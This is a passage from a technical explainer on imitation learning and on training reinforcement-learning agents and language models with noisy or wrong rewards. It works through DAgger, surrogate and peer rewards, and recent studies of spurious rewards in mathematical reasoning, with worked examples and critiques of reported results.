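Here $J$ is the expected number of points lost, $\hat\pi$ is the cloned policy and $\pi^*$ is the expert.

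Take $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, and assume that the expert loses nothing. The policy is then guaranteed to lose at most $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$ points. But no policy can lose more than 100 points in 100 steps, so this guarantee holds even for the worst one. At $\epsilon = 0.02$ the formula gives 200, which is just as uninformative. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 points would require an error rate of 0.001.

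The actual loss can be anywhere in this range. If the car errs with probability 0.01 at each step and never recovers, it loses about 37 points on average. If it recovers from every error by the next step, it loses about one. A policy that always turns the wrong way at the first step can lose all 100, even if it would be right in the other 99 situations that the expert recorded and so has an error rate of only 1% on the recordings. A low error rate on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that a policy will work.

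More demonstrations help because they cover more situations. Lee and colleagues trained a policy to pick up four objects and put each in a container. It succeeded in 19% of trials with 10 teleoperated demonstrations per task, 35% with 30, and 47% with 50. Recording the largest set, 200 demonstrations in all, took only 5.3 person-hours, so teaching a robot one narrow task need not take much human time. The time adds up when a robot must learn many tasks. A policy trained on the same 200 demonstrations succeeded in only 3% of trials on seven other tasks, such as pouring and opening an air fryer.

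The quality of demonstrations matters too. Zhao and colleagues trained policies in simulation on 50 demonstrations from either a program or a person. The policy trained on the program's demonstrations handed a cube from one arm to the other in 86% of trials, compared with 50% for the policy trained on the person's. All the human demonstrations had succeeded, but people vary how they move and pause at odd moments, so the data contain different actions for nearly the same situation, which makes the next action harder to predict. A laboratory that hires less skilled operators to collect more data may lose some of the benefit of the extra data.

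### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

One remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner actually reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method for this called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). In the parking example, the driver first records ordinary demonstrations and the computer trains a policy on them. The policy then drives, and the driver says what they would have done at each moment. The computer adds these answers to the earlier data and trains a new policy on all of it, and the cycle repeats.

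*Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) sets out the cycle in formulas. In round $i$, a mixture of the expert and the current learner controls the car:

$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat\pi_i$$

At each step the expert acts with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner acts otherwise. The expert's share can start at 1 and shrink as the learner improves. The next policy is the one that best matches the expert over all the situations $D$ gathered so far:

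$$\hat\pi_{i+1} = \arg\min_{\pi}\sum_{s\in D}\ell\big(\pi(s),\pi^*(s)\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proved that the best policy from these rounds loses at most about $uT\epsilon$ points more than the expert. Here $u$ is the most points that a single mistake can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a mistake loses one point, the example with $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$ gives a limit of about 1 instead of 100. If the expert needs five steps to straighten the car, the limit is about 5. If the mistake breaks a headlamp and ruins the attempt, $u$ is 100 and the limit is back to 100, which guarantees nothing. The result also requires enough rounds, and $\epsilon$ now means the error rate that the best available policy could achieve on all the situations gathered, including the awkward ones the learner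 got into. This may be higher than the error rate on clean demonstrations.

DAgger takes more of the expert's time, and the work is less natural. Ten attempts of 100 steps each produce 1,000 situations that the expert must answer, and the next round produces another 1,000. An ALOHA station records 50 times a second, so a ten-second attempt contains 500 situations, and each answer consists of 14 numbers, mostly joint positions. Nobody can write these down, so the operator would have to move the control arms as if steering a robot that does not follow them. Zhao and colleagues consider this kind of labelling slow and unnatural. In some variants of DAgger, the operator takes over only when the robot is going wrong, but someone must then watch every attempt. For a language model, an expert would have to read an unfinished proof, find the first bad line and continue correctly from there, which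 can take longer than writing a new proof.

Zhao and colleagues instead reduced the number of decisions by having the policy plan a block of future actions at once. A task of 500 steps then requires five decisions if each block has 100 steps. In simulation, average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with blocks of 100. The method needs no extra expert time, but the robot acts for two seconds at a time without new observations, and success fell slightly with longer blocks. On real tasks, policies trained on 50 demonstrations succeeded in 64% to 96% of trials. The objects' starting positions varied only along a 15-centimetre line, so the results don't show that 50 demonstrations would be enough in an ordinary kitchen.

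### Tasks that no human can demonstrate well

Some tasks, such as threading a cable tie, are easy by hand but hard to do through a robot. With ALOHA, the operator must pass the tie through a loop 3 millimetres wide, using arms accurate only to 5–8 millimetres. Zhao and colleagues collected 100 successful demonstrations, twice their usual number, but the policy still succeeded in only 20% of trials. They attribute this partly to the camera images, in which the black tie was barely visible against a dark background. Better equipment could solve such problems, so the obstacle is still cost.

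Experts cannot demonstrate some other tasks at all, however much they are paid. A four-legged robot keeps its balance by adjusting a dozen joints many times a second, and no operator could control each joint fast enough. Similarly, nobody can write an example solution to a mathematical problem that is still unsolved.

A program can sometimes provide the demonstrations instead of a human. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell used a near-optimal planner as the expert for the video game Super Mario Bros., where it could supply the right move in any situation for as long as needed. In Wang, Li and colleagues' *SUN* (2026), a controller learns in a simulator that gives it the exact position of every object. It then produces demonstrations more than ten times as fast as a human teleoperator, and a second policy learns to copy them from sensor data alone. But the controller first had to learn the task, which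 required a reward and an automatic check of success. People can often supply such a check even when they can't demonstrate the task. For example, someone who couldn't steer the four-legged robot's joints can still see whether it has fallen over.

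## How random errors in a reward affect learning, and how to correct them

An automatic check of success, such as a sensor that detects whether a robot has fallen over, is sometimes wrong. If its errors are random, with a probability that depends only on whether the attempt actually succeeded, their effect on the average reward is easy to calculate.

### What errors do to the average

Suppose that the true reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and that an action succeeds with probability $p$. The grader records a 1 in two cases. Either the action succeeds and the grader notices, which has probability $p(1-e_+)$, or it fails and the grader passes it by mistake, which has probability $(1-p)e_-$. Writing $\tilde r$ for the recorded reward, the average is

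$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = p(1-e_+) + (1-p)e_- = (1-e_+-e_-)\,p + e_-$$

Since $p$ is also the average true reward, random errors multiply that average by $1-e_+-e_-$ and then add $e_-$. The multiplier and the added term are the same for every action.

Suppose a car can park in two ways, which succeed 80% and 60% of the time. If successes are recorded as failures with probability $e_+ = 0.2$ and failures as successes with probability $e_- = 0.1$, the first way has an average recorded reward of $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.66$ and the second has 0.52. The better way still has the higher average, but the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14, so the car needs more practice to detect it.

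Now suppose the grader misses half of the first action's successes, perhaps because that action leaves the car at a slight angle that the sensor handles badly. The grader's error rates for the second action stay the same. The first action then scores $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.42$, while the second still scores 0.52, so their order reverses. This happens whenever the grader misses more than 37.5% of the first action's successes.

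Measuring the overall error rate would not reveal the problem. If the car tries both actions equally often, this grader misses about 37% of all successes. A grader that missed 37% of each action's successes would have the same overall error rate, but it would give the first action 0.52 and the second 0.42, so the car would correctly learn to prefer the first action instead of the second.

Random errors favour the worse action only when $e_+ + e_-$ exceeds 1, because the multiplier in the formula is then negative. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested this on a small language model that wrote Python programs, training it on unit test results that they flipped at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first try. The table gives its success rate after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs.

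| $e_+$ | $e_-$ | $1-e_+-e_-$ | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

In the last row, the two parking actions would score 0.52 and 0.54. That small difference in the wrong direction destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Rad and colleagues also predict that random errors with a positive multiplier only slow learning, and that the model eventually gets as good as it would have with correct rewards. Their runs were too short to test that.

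A reward with a negative multiplier still contains information, since anyone who knew about it could reverse every grade.

### Correcting with known noise rates

In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan and colleagues showed how to correct for random label errors in classification. A classifier learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly its prediction fits the label. They replaced the usual loss with one whose average over the random errors equals the loss on the correct label. Wang, Liu and Li applied the same idea to rewards in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) and called the corrected reward a surrogate reward.

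Let $x_1$ be the number the policy receives when the grader reports success, and $x_0$ the number it receives when the grader reports failure. The aim is that a real success earns 1 on average and a real failure earns 0:

$$(1-e_+)\,x_1 + e_+\,x_0 = 1$$

$$e_-\,x_1 + (1-e_-)\,x_0 = 0$$

These are two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

$$x_1 = \frac{1-e_-}{1-e_+-e_-}, \qquad x_0 = \frac{-e_-}{1-e_+-e_-}$$

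To correct the recorded reward, we subtract $e_-$ and divide the result by $1-e_+-e_-$. For Natarajan and colleagues' loss, the two equations have the losses for the two possible labels on their right-hand sides instead of 1 and 0.

With $e_+ = 0.2$ and $e_- = 0.1$, a reported success is worth about 1.29 and a reported failure about −0.14. The grader passes the first parking action 66% of the time, so that action averages $0.66 \times 1.29 - 0.34 \times 0.14 = 0.8$, its true success rate. The second action averages 0.6. If the noise rates sum to more than 1, the denominator is negative, so the formula automatically reverses the grades. In the video game Pong, Wang, Liu and Li swapped the rewards for winning and losing a point in 60% to 90% of cases, and agents that received the corrected reward still learned to play well.

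With more than two levels of reward, the correction has one equation for each level. It also matters more, because random errors can reverse the order of two actions' average rewards even when most readings are right. Suppose the possible rewards are 0, 5 and 10, and the grader reads a 10 as a 0 in 60% of cases but makes no other mistakes. An action that always earns 10 then averages 4, less than an action that always earns 5. The surrogate reward for a reading of 10 is 25, which restores the average to $0.4 \times 25 = 10$. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends this model of errors to continuous rewards.

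In practice the designer doesn't know the noise rates, so Wang, Liu and Li estimate them by majority vote. The agent stores the rewards it has received for each action in each state, treats the most common one as the truth, and counts how often the others disagree. This requires the same action in the same state to always earn the same true reward. Otherwise, the agent would count ordinary variation in the true reward as the grader's error. The agent must also return to each state often, so for a simulated pendulum they divided the possible positions and speeds into 16,000 states. In Atari video games the same image rarely comes up twice, so they treated 32 neighbouring images as one state.

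The vote also works only if the grader is right more often than wrong. If a parking sensor is usually wrong in the dark, the majority vote there would be wrong too, and the method would record the sensor's errors as the truth. Wang, Liu and Li suggest keeping separate noise rates for different states when errors depend on the situation. Separate rates for each action would also fix the reversed order in the parking example. With $e_+ = 0.5$ for the first action, its corrected average is $(0.42 - 0.1)/0.4 = 0.8$. But someone has to estimate the 0.5, probably by checking a sample of attempts with a better grader, which again costs money.

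### Correcting without noise rates

The 2021 paper by Wang and colleagues does without the estimates. It borrows an idea called correlated agreement from research on paying people to label data. If nobody knows the right labels, an employer might pay two workers whenever they give the same answer, but then both could earn the maximum by answering "yes" to everything. Correlated agreement therefore reduces their pay according to how often their answers match on *different* questions, picked at random. Two workers who always say "yes" match just as often on different questions as on the same one, so they earn nothing.

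Wang and colleagues put the policy in the place of one worker and the weak supervision in the place of the other. In their toy example, a weak demonstrator takes action 1 in three states and action 0 in a fourth, and the policy has memorised all four. It agrees with the demonstrator every time, so without a penalty it scores 1. For the penalty, pair the policy's action in one random state with the demonstrator's action in another random state. Both are 1 with probability $0.75^2$ and both are 0 with probability $0.25^2$, so they match with probability 0.625. The policy's score is

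$$1 - (0.75^2 + 0.25^2) = 0.375$$

A policy that took action 1 everywhere would agree with the demonstrator in 75% of states, but it would also match 75% of the random pairs, so its score would drop from 0.75 to 0. The penalty removes the credit a policy can get by copying the most common label. It does not identify which labels are wrong, and of the 16 ways to assign the two actions to the four states, the one that memorises the demonstrator's labels still scores highest.

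Applied to rewards, the method becomes very simple. Each time the agent receives a reward, it subtracts another recorded reward $\tilde r'$, drawn at random from all states and actions:

$$\tilde r_{\text{peer}} = \tilde r - \xi\,\tilde r'$$

The number $\xi$ sets the strength of the penalty. (The paper uses the same penalty for imitation.) Let $\bar p$ be the average true reward of the random draws. With $\xi = 1$, the average peer reward is

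$$\big[(1-e_+-e_-)\,p + e_-\big] - \big[(1-e_+-e_-)\,\bar p + e_-\big] = (1-e_+-e_-)(p - \bar p)$$

The unknown $e_-$ cancels out. If $\bar p$ is 0.5, a random draw averages 0.45, and the two parking actions score $0.66 - 0.45 = 0.21$ and $0.52 - 0.45 = 0.07$. The gap is still 0.14 because the peer reward isn't divided by 0.7. In principle this is harmless, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy.

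Because the peer reward is computed without the noise rates, it can correct only some kinds of error. It requires $e_+ + e_- < 1$, because it can't detect that the grades are inverted. For more than two levels of reward, the proof assumes that the chance of any particular wrong reading is the same whatever the true reward was, which excludes a grader that reads 10 as 0 but never misreads 5. The peer reward also can't correct the systematic error in the parking example, because subtracting the same average from 0.42 and 0.52 leaves them in the wrong order. A surrogate reward that uses one pair of noise rates for both actions, summing to less than 1, also keeps that wrong order.

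### The price in extra samples

Both corrections leave the learner needing more data than it would with true rewards. Wang and colleagues prove that the number of samples grows by a factor of at most the order of

$$\frac{1}{(1-e_+-e_-)^2}$$

and the bound for the surrogate reward has the same form. The square arises because errors shrink the gap between two actions in direct proportion to the multiplier, while the uncertainty in an average falls only with the square root of the number of samples. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of samples needed to see it.

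With $e_+ = 0.2$ and $e_- = 0.1$, the factor is $1/0.7^2$, or about 2. With both rates at 0.4, it is $1/0.2^2 = 25$. At those higher rates, the surrogate reward is 3 for a reported success and −2 for a reported failure. It averages 1 for a real success, but each individual reward is far from 1, so the learner must collect many before the average settles.

This gives a rough test of whether a cheap grader saves money. If grading is the main expense, a grader with both error rates at 0.4 must cost less than about 1/25 as much per reward as an accurate one. At the milder noise level, half the price is low enough. If attempts are also expensive, as with a real robot, the grader must be cheaper still, because the extra rewards require extra attempts. These figures are only a guide, because the proof leaves out constant factors and assumes an idealised learner that can sample any action in any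 state.

### Results on CartPole

Wang and colleagues tested their method on CartPole, a simulation in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. An attempt ends when the pole tips too far or after 200 steps, so 200 is the best possible score. They used rewards of +1 and −1 and flipped each with the same probability $e$. The learner was a deep Q-network (DQN), which predicts the total future reward of each action, or a variant of it, the dueling DQN. Each trained for 10,000 steps, and the researchers repeated every experiment ten times. The peer reward used $\xi = 0.2$. These are the average scores at the end of training:

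| Learner | $e$ | Uncorrected | Surrogate reward | Peer reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling DQN | 0.1 | 185.2 | 183.9 | 198.5 |
| Dueling DQN | 0.2 | 168.8 | 165.1 | 195.5 |
| Dueling DQN | 0.3 | 177.1 | 192.2 | 174.1 |
| Dueling DQN | 0.4 | 185.5 | 179.2 | 191.8 |
| DQN | 0.1 | 189.3 | 188.3 | 177.2 |
| DQN | 0.2 | 189.7 | 192.7 | 170.0 |
| DQN | 0.3 | 183.2 | 185.4 | 190.5 |
| DQN | 0.4 | 169.7 | 184.8 | 183.1 |

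With true rewards, the dueling DQN scored about 196 and the DQN about 184.

Peer reward did not consistently lead to higher scores in these results, although the paper concludes that it did. With the dueling DQN, it scored highest at three of the four noise levels. At $e = 0.3$ it scored 174.1, behind the surrogate reward (192.2) and the uncorrected one (177.1), and its results varied widely from run to run. With the ordinary DQN, it scored lowest at the two lowest noise levels. Averaged over all four levels, peer reward scored about 11 points higher than the uncorrected reward with the dueling DQN and about 3 points lower with the ordinary DQN. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the ordinary DQN scored higher with uncorrected rewards than with true ones at $e = 0.1$ and $0.2$.

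The evidence on speed is better. Because every run had 10,000 steps, a learner that kept the pole up for longer made fewer attempts. Peer reward led to the fewest attempts in all eight comparisons. At $e = 0.4$, the dueling DQN made 107 attempts with peer reward, 126 with surrogate reward and 163 without correction, so an average attempt lasted about 94 steps with peer reward and 61 without correction. At the three lower noise levels, the dueling DQN made fewer attempts with peer reward than with true rewards (85 to 89, compared with 101), which noise removal can't explain because the true rewards had no noise.

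### Why correction helps at all

If random errors don't change how the actions rank, uncorrected rewards should eventually produce the same policy as corrected ones. Wang and colleagues give several reasons why correcting the rewards might still help.

The first explanation concerns the constant that errors add to the average reward. With a reward of 0 or 1 and both error rates at 0.4, the average recorded reward is $0.2p + 0.4$, or $0.2(p + 2)$. The quantity that matters, $p$, varies by at most 1 and is added to a constant of 2. The peer reward's constant is never larger than 1 on the same scale, which may make the useful differences easier for a network to learn. This is plausible in general but doesn't fit the paper's own CartPole test, where the rewards are +1 and −1 and both errors are equally likely. The false positives and false negatives then cancel, so the average recorded reward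 is $(1-2e)$ times the true one, with no constant to remove.

They also argue that peer reward breaks ties. If two states have earned identical rewards so far, subtracting random draws makes one look better, and the agent acts on the difference. In one of their simulations, with 40% of rewards flipped, this broke ties in 23.1% of all comparisons. Slightly more than half of the resulting decisions were right (11.7 percentage points against 11.4), which is close to chance. Breaking ties could still help early in training by making the agent try more things, but so would any other source of randomness.

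Finally, they suggest that peer reward happens to put the rewards on a scale that suits the learning algorithm. If every true reward in CartPole is +1, as in the 2018 paper, the average peer reward with $\xi = 0.2$ is exactly 0.8 times the average uncorrected reward. The correction then just makes the reward slightly smaller and adds some randomness. Training on uncorrected rewards multiplied by 0.8 would show how much of the benefit comes from scale, but their paper compares peer reward only with true, uncorrected and surrogate rewards.

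A stronger reason to correct rewards is that the added constant can change which policy is best. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same when an attempt never ends, because every policy then collects the same total from the constant. Real attempts end, and the policy often influences when. Suppose the parking sensor checks the car at every step with $e_+ = 0.2$ and $e_- = 0.1$, and only a real success ends the attempt early. Ignoring the discount, a car that parks at step 20 collects $19 \times 0.1 + 0.8 = 2.7$ points on average, while a car that drives around until time runs out at step 60 collects 6. Never parking earns more, even though the errors are random and their rates sum to only 0.3. With the surrogate reward, the two cars average 1 and 0 points.

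In one experiment in the 2018 paper, Wang, Liu and Li used a version of CartPole in which the true reward is +1 at every step, and changed 70% of these rewards to −1. The noise rates sum to 0.7, well below 1. But an average step now earns $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, so keeping the pole up for 200 steps earns −80 on average, while dropping it after ten earns −4. Without correction, the dueling DQN learned to drop the pole after about 12 steps. With the surrogate reward and known noise rates, it scored 195. When the researchers changed only 30% of the rewards, an average step still earned +0.4, and the uncorrected learner scored 169. In the 70% case, the correction changed which policy was best, and the gain was far larger than any in the 2021 comparison.

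Peer reward can cause the same problem because it also subtracts a constant. If every true reward is +1 and both errors are equally likely, the average peer reward per step is $(1-\xi)(1-2e)$. At $\xi = 1$, the value used in the proof, this average is zero, and the learner has no reason to keep the pole up. Wang and colleagues found that values between 0.1 and 0.4 worked reasonably well, though 0.4 could disturb later training when there was little noise. The method doesn't require knowing the noise rates, but it does require choosing $\xi$, and a bad choice can change what the policy learns to do in tasks where attempts vary in length.

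Language models trained on groups of answers mostly avoid the difficulty, because each answer gets one reward regardless of its length. As Gupta and Joshi point out, subtracting the group's average also removes the constant that false passes add, much as peer reward does. The noise still shrinks the signal, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports gains of up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics from using estimated noise rates to correct for this.

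## Training language models with wrong or missing answers

In mathematics, a program usually grades a language model by comparing its final answer with an answer key. If random errors only slow learning, a cheap, partly wrong key might be good enough. In mid-2025, two papers seemed to show that the key hardly mattered.

### Large gains from wrong and random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model from Alibaba, using GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same question. They varied only what earned a reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

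| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

To get wrong answers, Shao and colleagues took the model's most common answer to each question and kept only the questions where that answer differed from the answer key. Rewarding correct answers had a clearer advantage on the 2025 AIME, a competition held after the model's training data ends, where the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

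Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped correct rewards at random instead. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from the same family, with PPO, an older method that compares each answer's reward with a learned prediction. The model peaked at 75.85% on MATH-500 with accurate rewards and at 72.02% with 40% of them flipped. With 50% flipped, training collapsed. In another run, they didn't check the answers and gave the model 0.025 points for each use of phrases such as "first I need to". It reached 70.21% before its solutions grew so long that they hit the length limit.

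Both groups concluded that the model already had most of the ability it needed, and that training brought it out. But Lv and colleagues report a starting score of 5%, while Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for the same model on the same test. The difference presumably comes from the prompt and from how each group extracted the final answer. Much of the 67-point gain may therefore come from learning to present answers in the form the grader expects, which is simpler than reasoning.

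### Gains that depend on the model

Other model families rarely improved in this way. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500 when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of its rewards. In Shao and colleagues' tests, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models improved significantly only with correct answers.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of Python code. The model wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Its answers were correct in 61% of the solutions with code and 28% of those without. Training with coin flips as rewards raised the share of solutions with code to about 95%. If both success rates had stayed the same, this increase alone would have raised the score from 49% to 59%, nearly half of the actual gain.

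A change of prompt could produce some of the gain without training. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each solution with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points, while the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell by 21.6. They also report in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, with official and standardised evaluations and found discrepancies. They argue that training should at least improve scores more than a better prompt does.

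Coin flips should have no effect on average, because they push each answer up as often as down. The explanation that Shao and colleagues favour is the limit that GRPO places on each update, called clipping. For each word, let $\rho$ be its new probability divided by its old one. Training raises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Once $\rho$ exceeds 1.2, a positive advantage has no further effect, and once it drops below 0.8, a negative advantage has none. A word that starts with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, because its probability can't exceed 1, but it reaches the lower limit at 0.72. Clipping therefore blocks only downward pushes on this word, and random rewards make it more likely on balance. A word that starts at 0.1 can reach both limits. The net effect is that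 the model does more of what it already tends to do.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, rewards assigned by coin flip no longer gave reliable improvement, though performance in individual runs still rose or fell by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds that clipping makes a model more certain of its outputs under such rewards. Greater certainty alone is not enough to improve accuracy, because the habits that training strengthens also have to be good ones.

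The model may also have seen the test questions before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to leaked test data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) interprets changes inside Qwen models as a switch from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. The second paper treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of the conclusion. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that the gains can occur without leaked data.

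Shao and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026. In the new abstract, they warn that even random rewards can give Qwen models large gains "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements". They now recommend using random and wrong rewards as a control in experiments on new training methods.

### Many of the wrong answers were right

A month later, Zhu and Kang (2026) reported in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that they had checked 20 of Shao and colleagues' supposedly wrong answers by hand and found eight correct. Some questions had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the right answer in a different format.

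To clean the whole set, Zhu and Kang asked GPT-5 Pro, a much stronger model, to list every valid answer to each question. A program compared the supposedly wrong answers with these lists, and GPT-5 then rechecked those that still seemed wrong. Zhu and Kang found no errors by GPT-5 in a final sample of 100. They removed 16.4% of the set, which left 12,769 questions.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO again, going through the questions three times with 16 attempts at each. The model trained on wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower than the one trained on correct answers on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another American competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, and on some tests did worse. When correct and wrong answers were mixed, the gap grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100%. Zhu and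 Kang stress that every level of noise did some harm, but a buyer might accept a loss of 1.5 points if the answer key were much cheaper.

The damage was greater when the model could try a question several times. The model trained on wrong answers did slightly better than the original with a single attempt, but scored up to 6.1 points lower with more attempts. Because the wrong answers were the ones the model already favoured, its average reward was 149% higher than with correct answers, so anyone who watched only the reward would have thought the wrong answers were better for training. The model also explored less, and its solutions to AIME problems shrank from an average of 1,343 tokens (words or parts of words) to 932.

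Zhu and Kang go too far in calling the earlier findings invalid. Rewards assigned by coin flip don't use an answer key, so mislabelled answers can't explain their effect, and Zhu and Kang did not repeat that test. They instead replaced each answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, which left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting score. With such a key, nearly every attempt is marked wrong, and a single match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87. The training may therefore have consisted mostly of rare, large updates towards accidental matches.

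### Why a wrong key differs from random flips

Suppose the right answer to a question is 12 and the model usually answers 12 or 15. If the grader flips each grade with probability 0.4, an answer of 12 gets 0.6 on average and an answer of 15 gets 0.4, so the model can still learn the right answer. If the grader instead applies the answer key without error, but the key wrongly lists 15, an answer of 12 always gets 0 and an answer of 15 always gets 1, so more training makes the model more likely to answer 15.

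Lv and colleagues' experiment lies between these cases. When they flipped a question, they flipped the grades of all four attempts at it, because they expected separate flips to do little harm. Every right answer to a flipped question was therefore graded as wrong, and every wrong answer as right. But the results they report cover 150 steps of 128 questions, at most 19,200 of the 57,000 available, so the model probably saw no question twice. The flips were also unrelated to the questions' content. A generally useful habit, such as checking the arithmetic, therefore helped on the 60% of questions with correct grades and hurt on the other 40%, so training still favoured it overall. The theory of random errors predicts that a model will still learn under these conditions.

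The wrong answers in a key can instead follow a pattern. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, they came from the model itself. If the model often drops a minus sign, training on such a key rewards that mistake on many questions and so reinforces it. Zhu and Kang add that mathematics graders are usually fixed programs, which give the same answer the same grade every time.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a wrong answer in the answer key can influence training only if the model sometimes produces that answer. If a typing error turns 12 into 1,274, the model's attempts will probably all be marked wrong, and the question only wastes computation. A cheap key full of typing errors could therefore be safer than an equally inaccurate key written by a model that makes the same mistakes as the model being trained.

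Lv and colleagues also tested graders whose mistakes arose naturally. They trained reward models, which are networks that predict how helpful people would find a response, to accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65%. They used each one to train Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended requests, and had GPT-4o compare the resulting models' responses. Measured by wins minus losses, the model trained with the 85% grader led the one trained with the 75% grader by only 4 percentage points, but led the one trained with the 65% grader by 25. The less accurate graders also gave scores that were closer together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wrong grades.

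Researchers disagree about whether even purely random errors do permanent damage or only delay learning, as Rad and colleagues predict. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this kind of prediction by training two small Qwen models on school mathematics with artificial grading errors. Giving the models many more attempts per question did not close the gap in accuracy.

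*Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that training on rewards with random errors still improves the model but leaves it permanently worse than accurate rewards would. The proof assumes that GRPO includes the common penalty for moving away from the original model. Errors weaken the reward but not the penalty, so the two balance before the model has improved as much. If the penalty is very small, the gap nearly disappears.

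### Corrections that assume random errors

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the noise corrections from classification to language models. It derives a "backward" correction, which uses the surrogate reward, and a "forward" one. Both assume that errors are random, but the paper's example of an error is systematic: a program that rejects 12/36 every time because the answer key has 1/3.

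Using the surrogate reward in GRPO doesn't change the advantages, because subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation cancels the surrogate reward's own subtraction and division. *Noise-corrected GRPO* therefore also replaces the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would have been without errors. Another version doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the correction multiplies every advantage by $1/(1-e_+-e_-)$, which strengthens the reward relative to the penalty.

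With artificial errors at rates of 0.4 and 0.5, the second version raised a small Qwen model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 48.4% to 56.3%, compared with 74.3% for accurate rewards. The paper also tested the first version with a real reward model as the grader. The score was 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with the surrogate reward alone, and 79.1% with both changes. The surrogate reward alone should make no difference in GRPO, so the drop of 3.7 points probably reflects chance variation between runs, and the gain of 2.6 points from both changes is smaller than that drop.

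To estimate the grader's error rates, the paper sets aside 20% of the training questions, alters the numbers in half of the correct answers, and counts how often the grader is wrong. This requires correct answers to those questions. It also tests the grader only on artificial mistakes, which may be easier to spot than a model's own plausible ones.

Zhu and Kang tested Cai and colleagues' forward correction, using the true error rate, on a key with 50% wrong answers. They also tried four other improved versions of GRPO. None beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every test, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points behind plain GRPO trained on correct answers. The example of 12 and 15 would suggest this result, because a correction based on one pair of error rates still leaves 15 ahead of 12.

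Zhu and Kang then studied mistakes that people had made. BIRD is a public collection of questions about databases, each with a query in the database language SQL that should find the answer. One researcher reviewed 600 of its training questions and proposed corrections, and another checked them. They found that 372 (62%) needed correcting. Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected version. On a test set that others had already corrected, models trained on the originals were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected version. Models that used the forward correction on the originals were still 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate. Checking 600 questions is a modest amount of work, and it improved accuracy more than the forward correction did.

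Knowing who supplied each label can help where a single error rate does not. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, trained language models to classify text using labels from many crowd workers. Their method learns a reliability $\beta_i$ for each worker $i$ along with the model, by assuming that a label $y$ has probability

$$\beta_i\,P(y) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

where $P(y)$ is the model's own prediction and $K$ is the number of possible labels. The model learns less from a surprising label if the worker is unreliable. Suppose that there are four possible labels and the model gives the worker's choice a probability of 5%. The label then has 64% of its normal influence if the worker's reliability is 0.9, but only 2% if it is 0.1. On three collections with workers of mixed reliability, the method beat the strongest alternative by an average of 2.9 points. It needs workers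 who differ, however, and would not detect a mistake that all of them make.

### Training without an answer key

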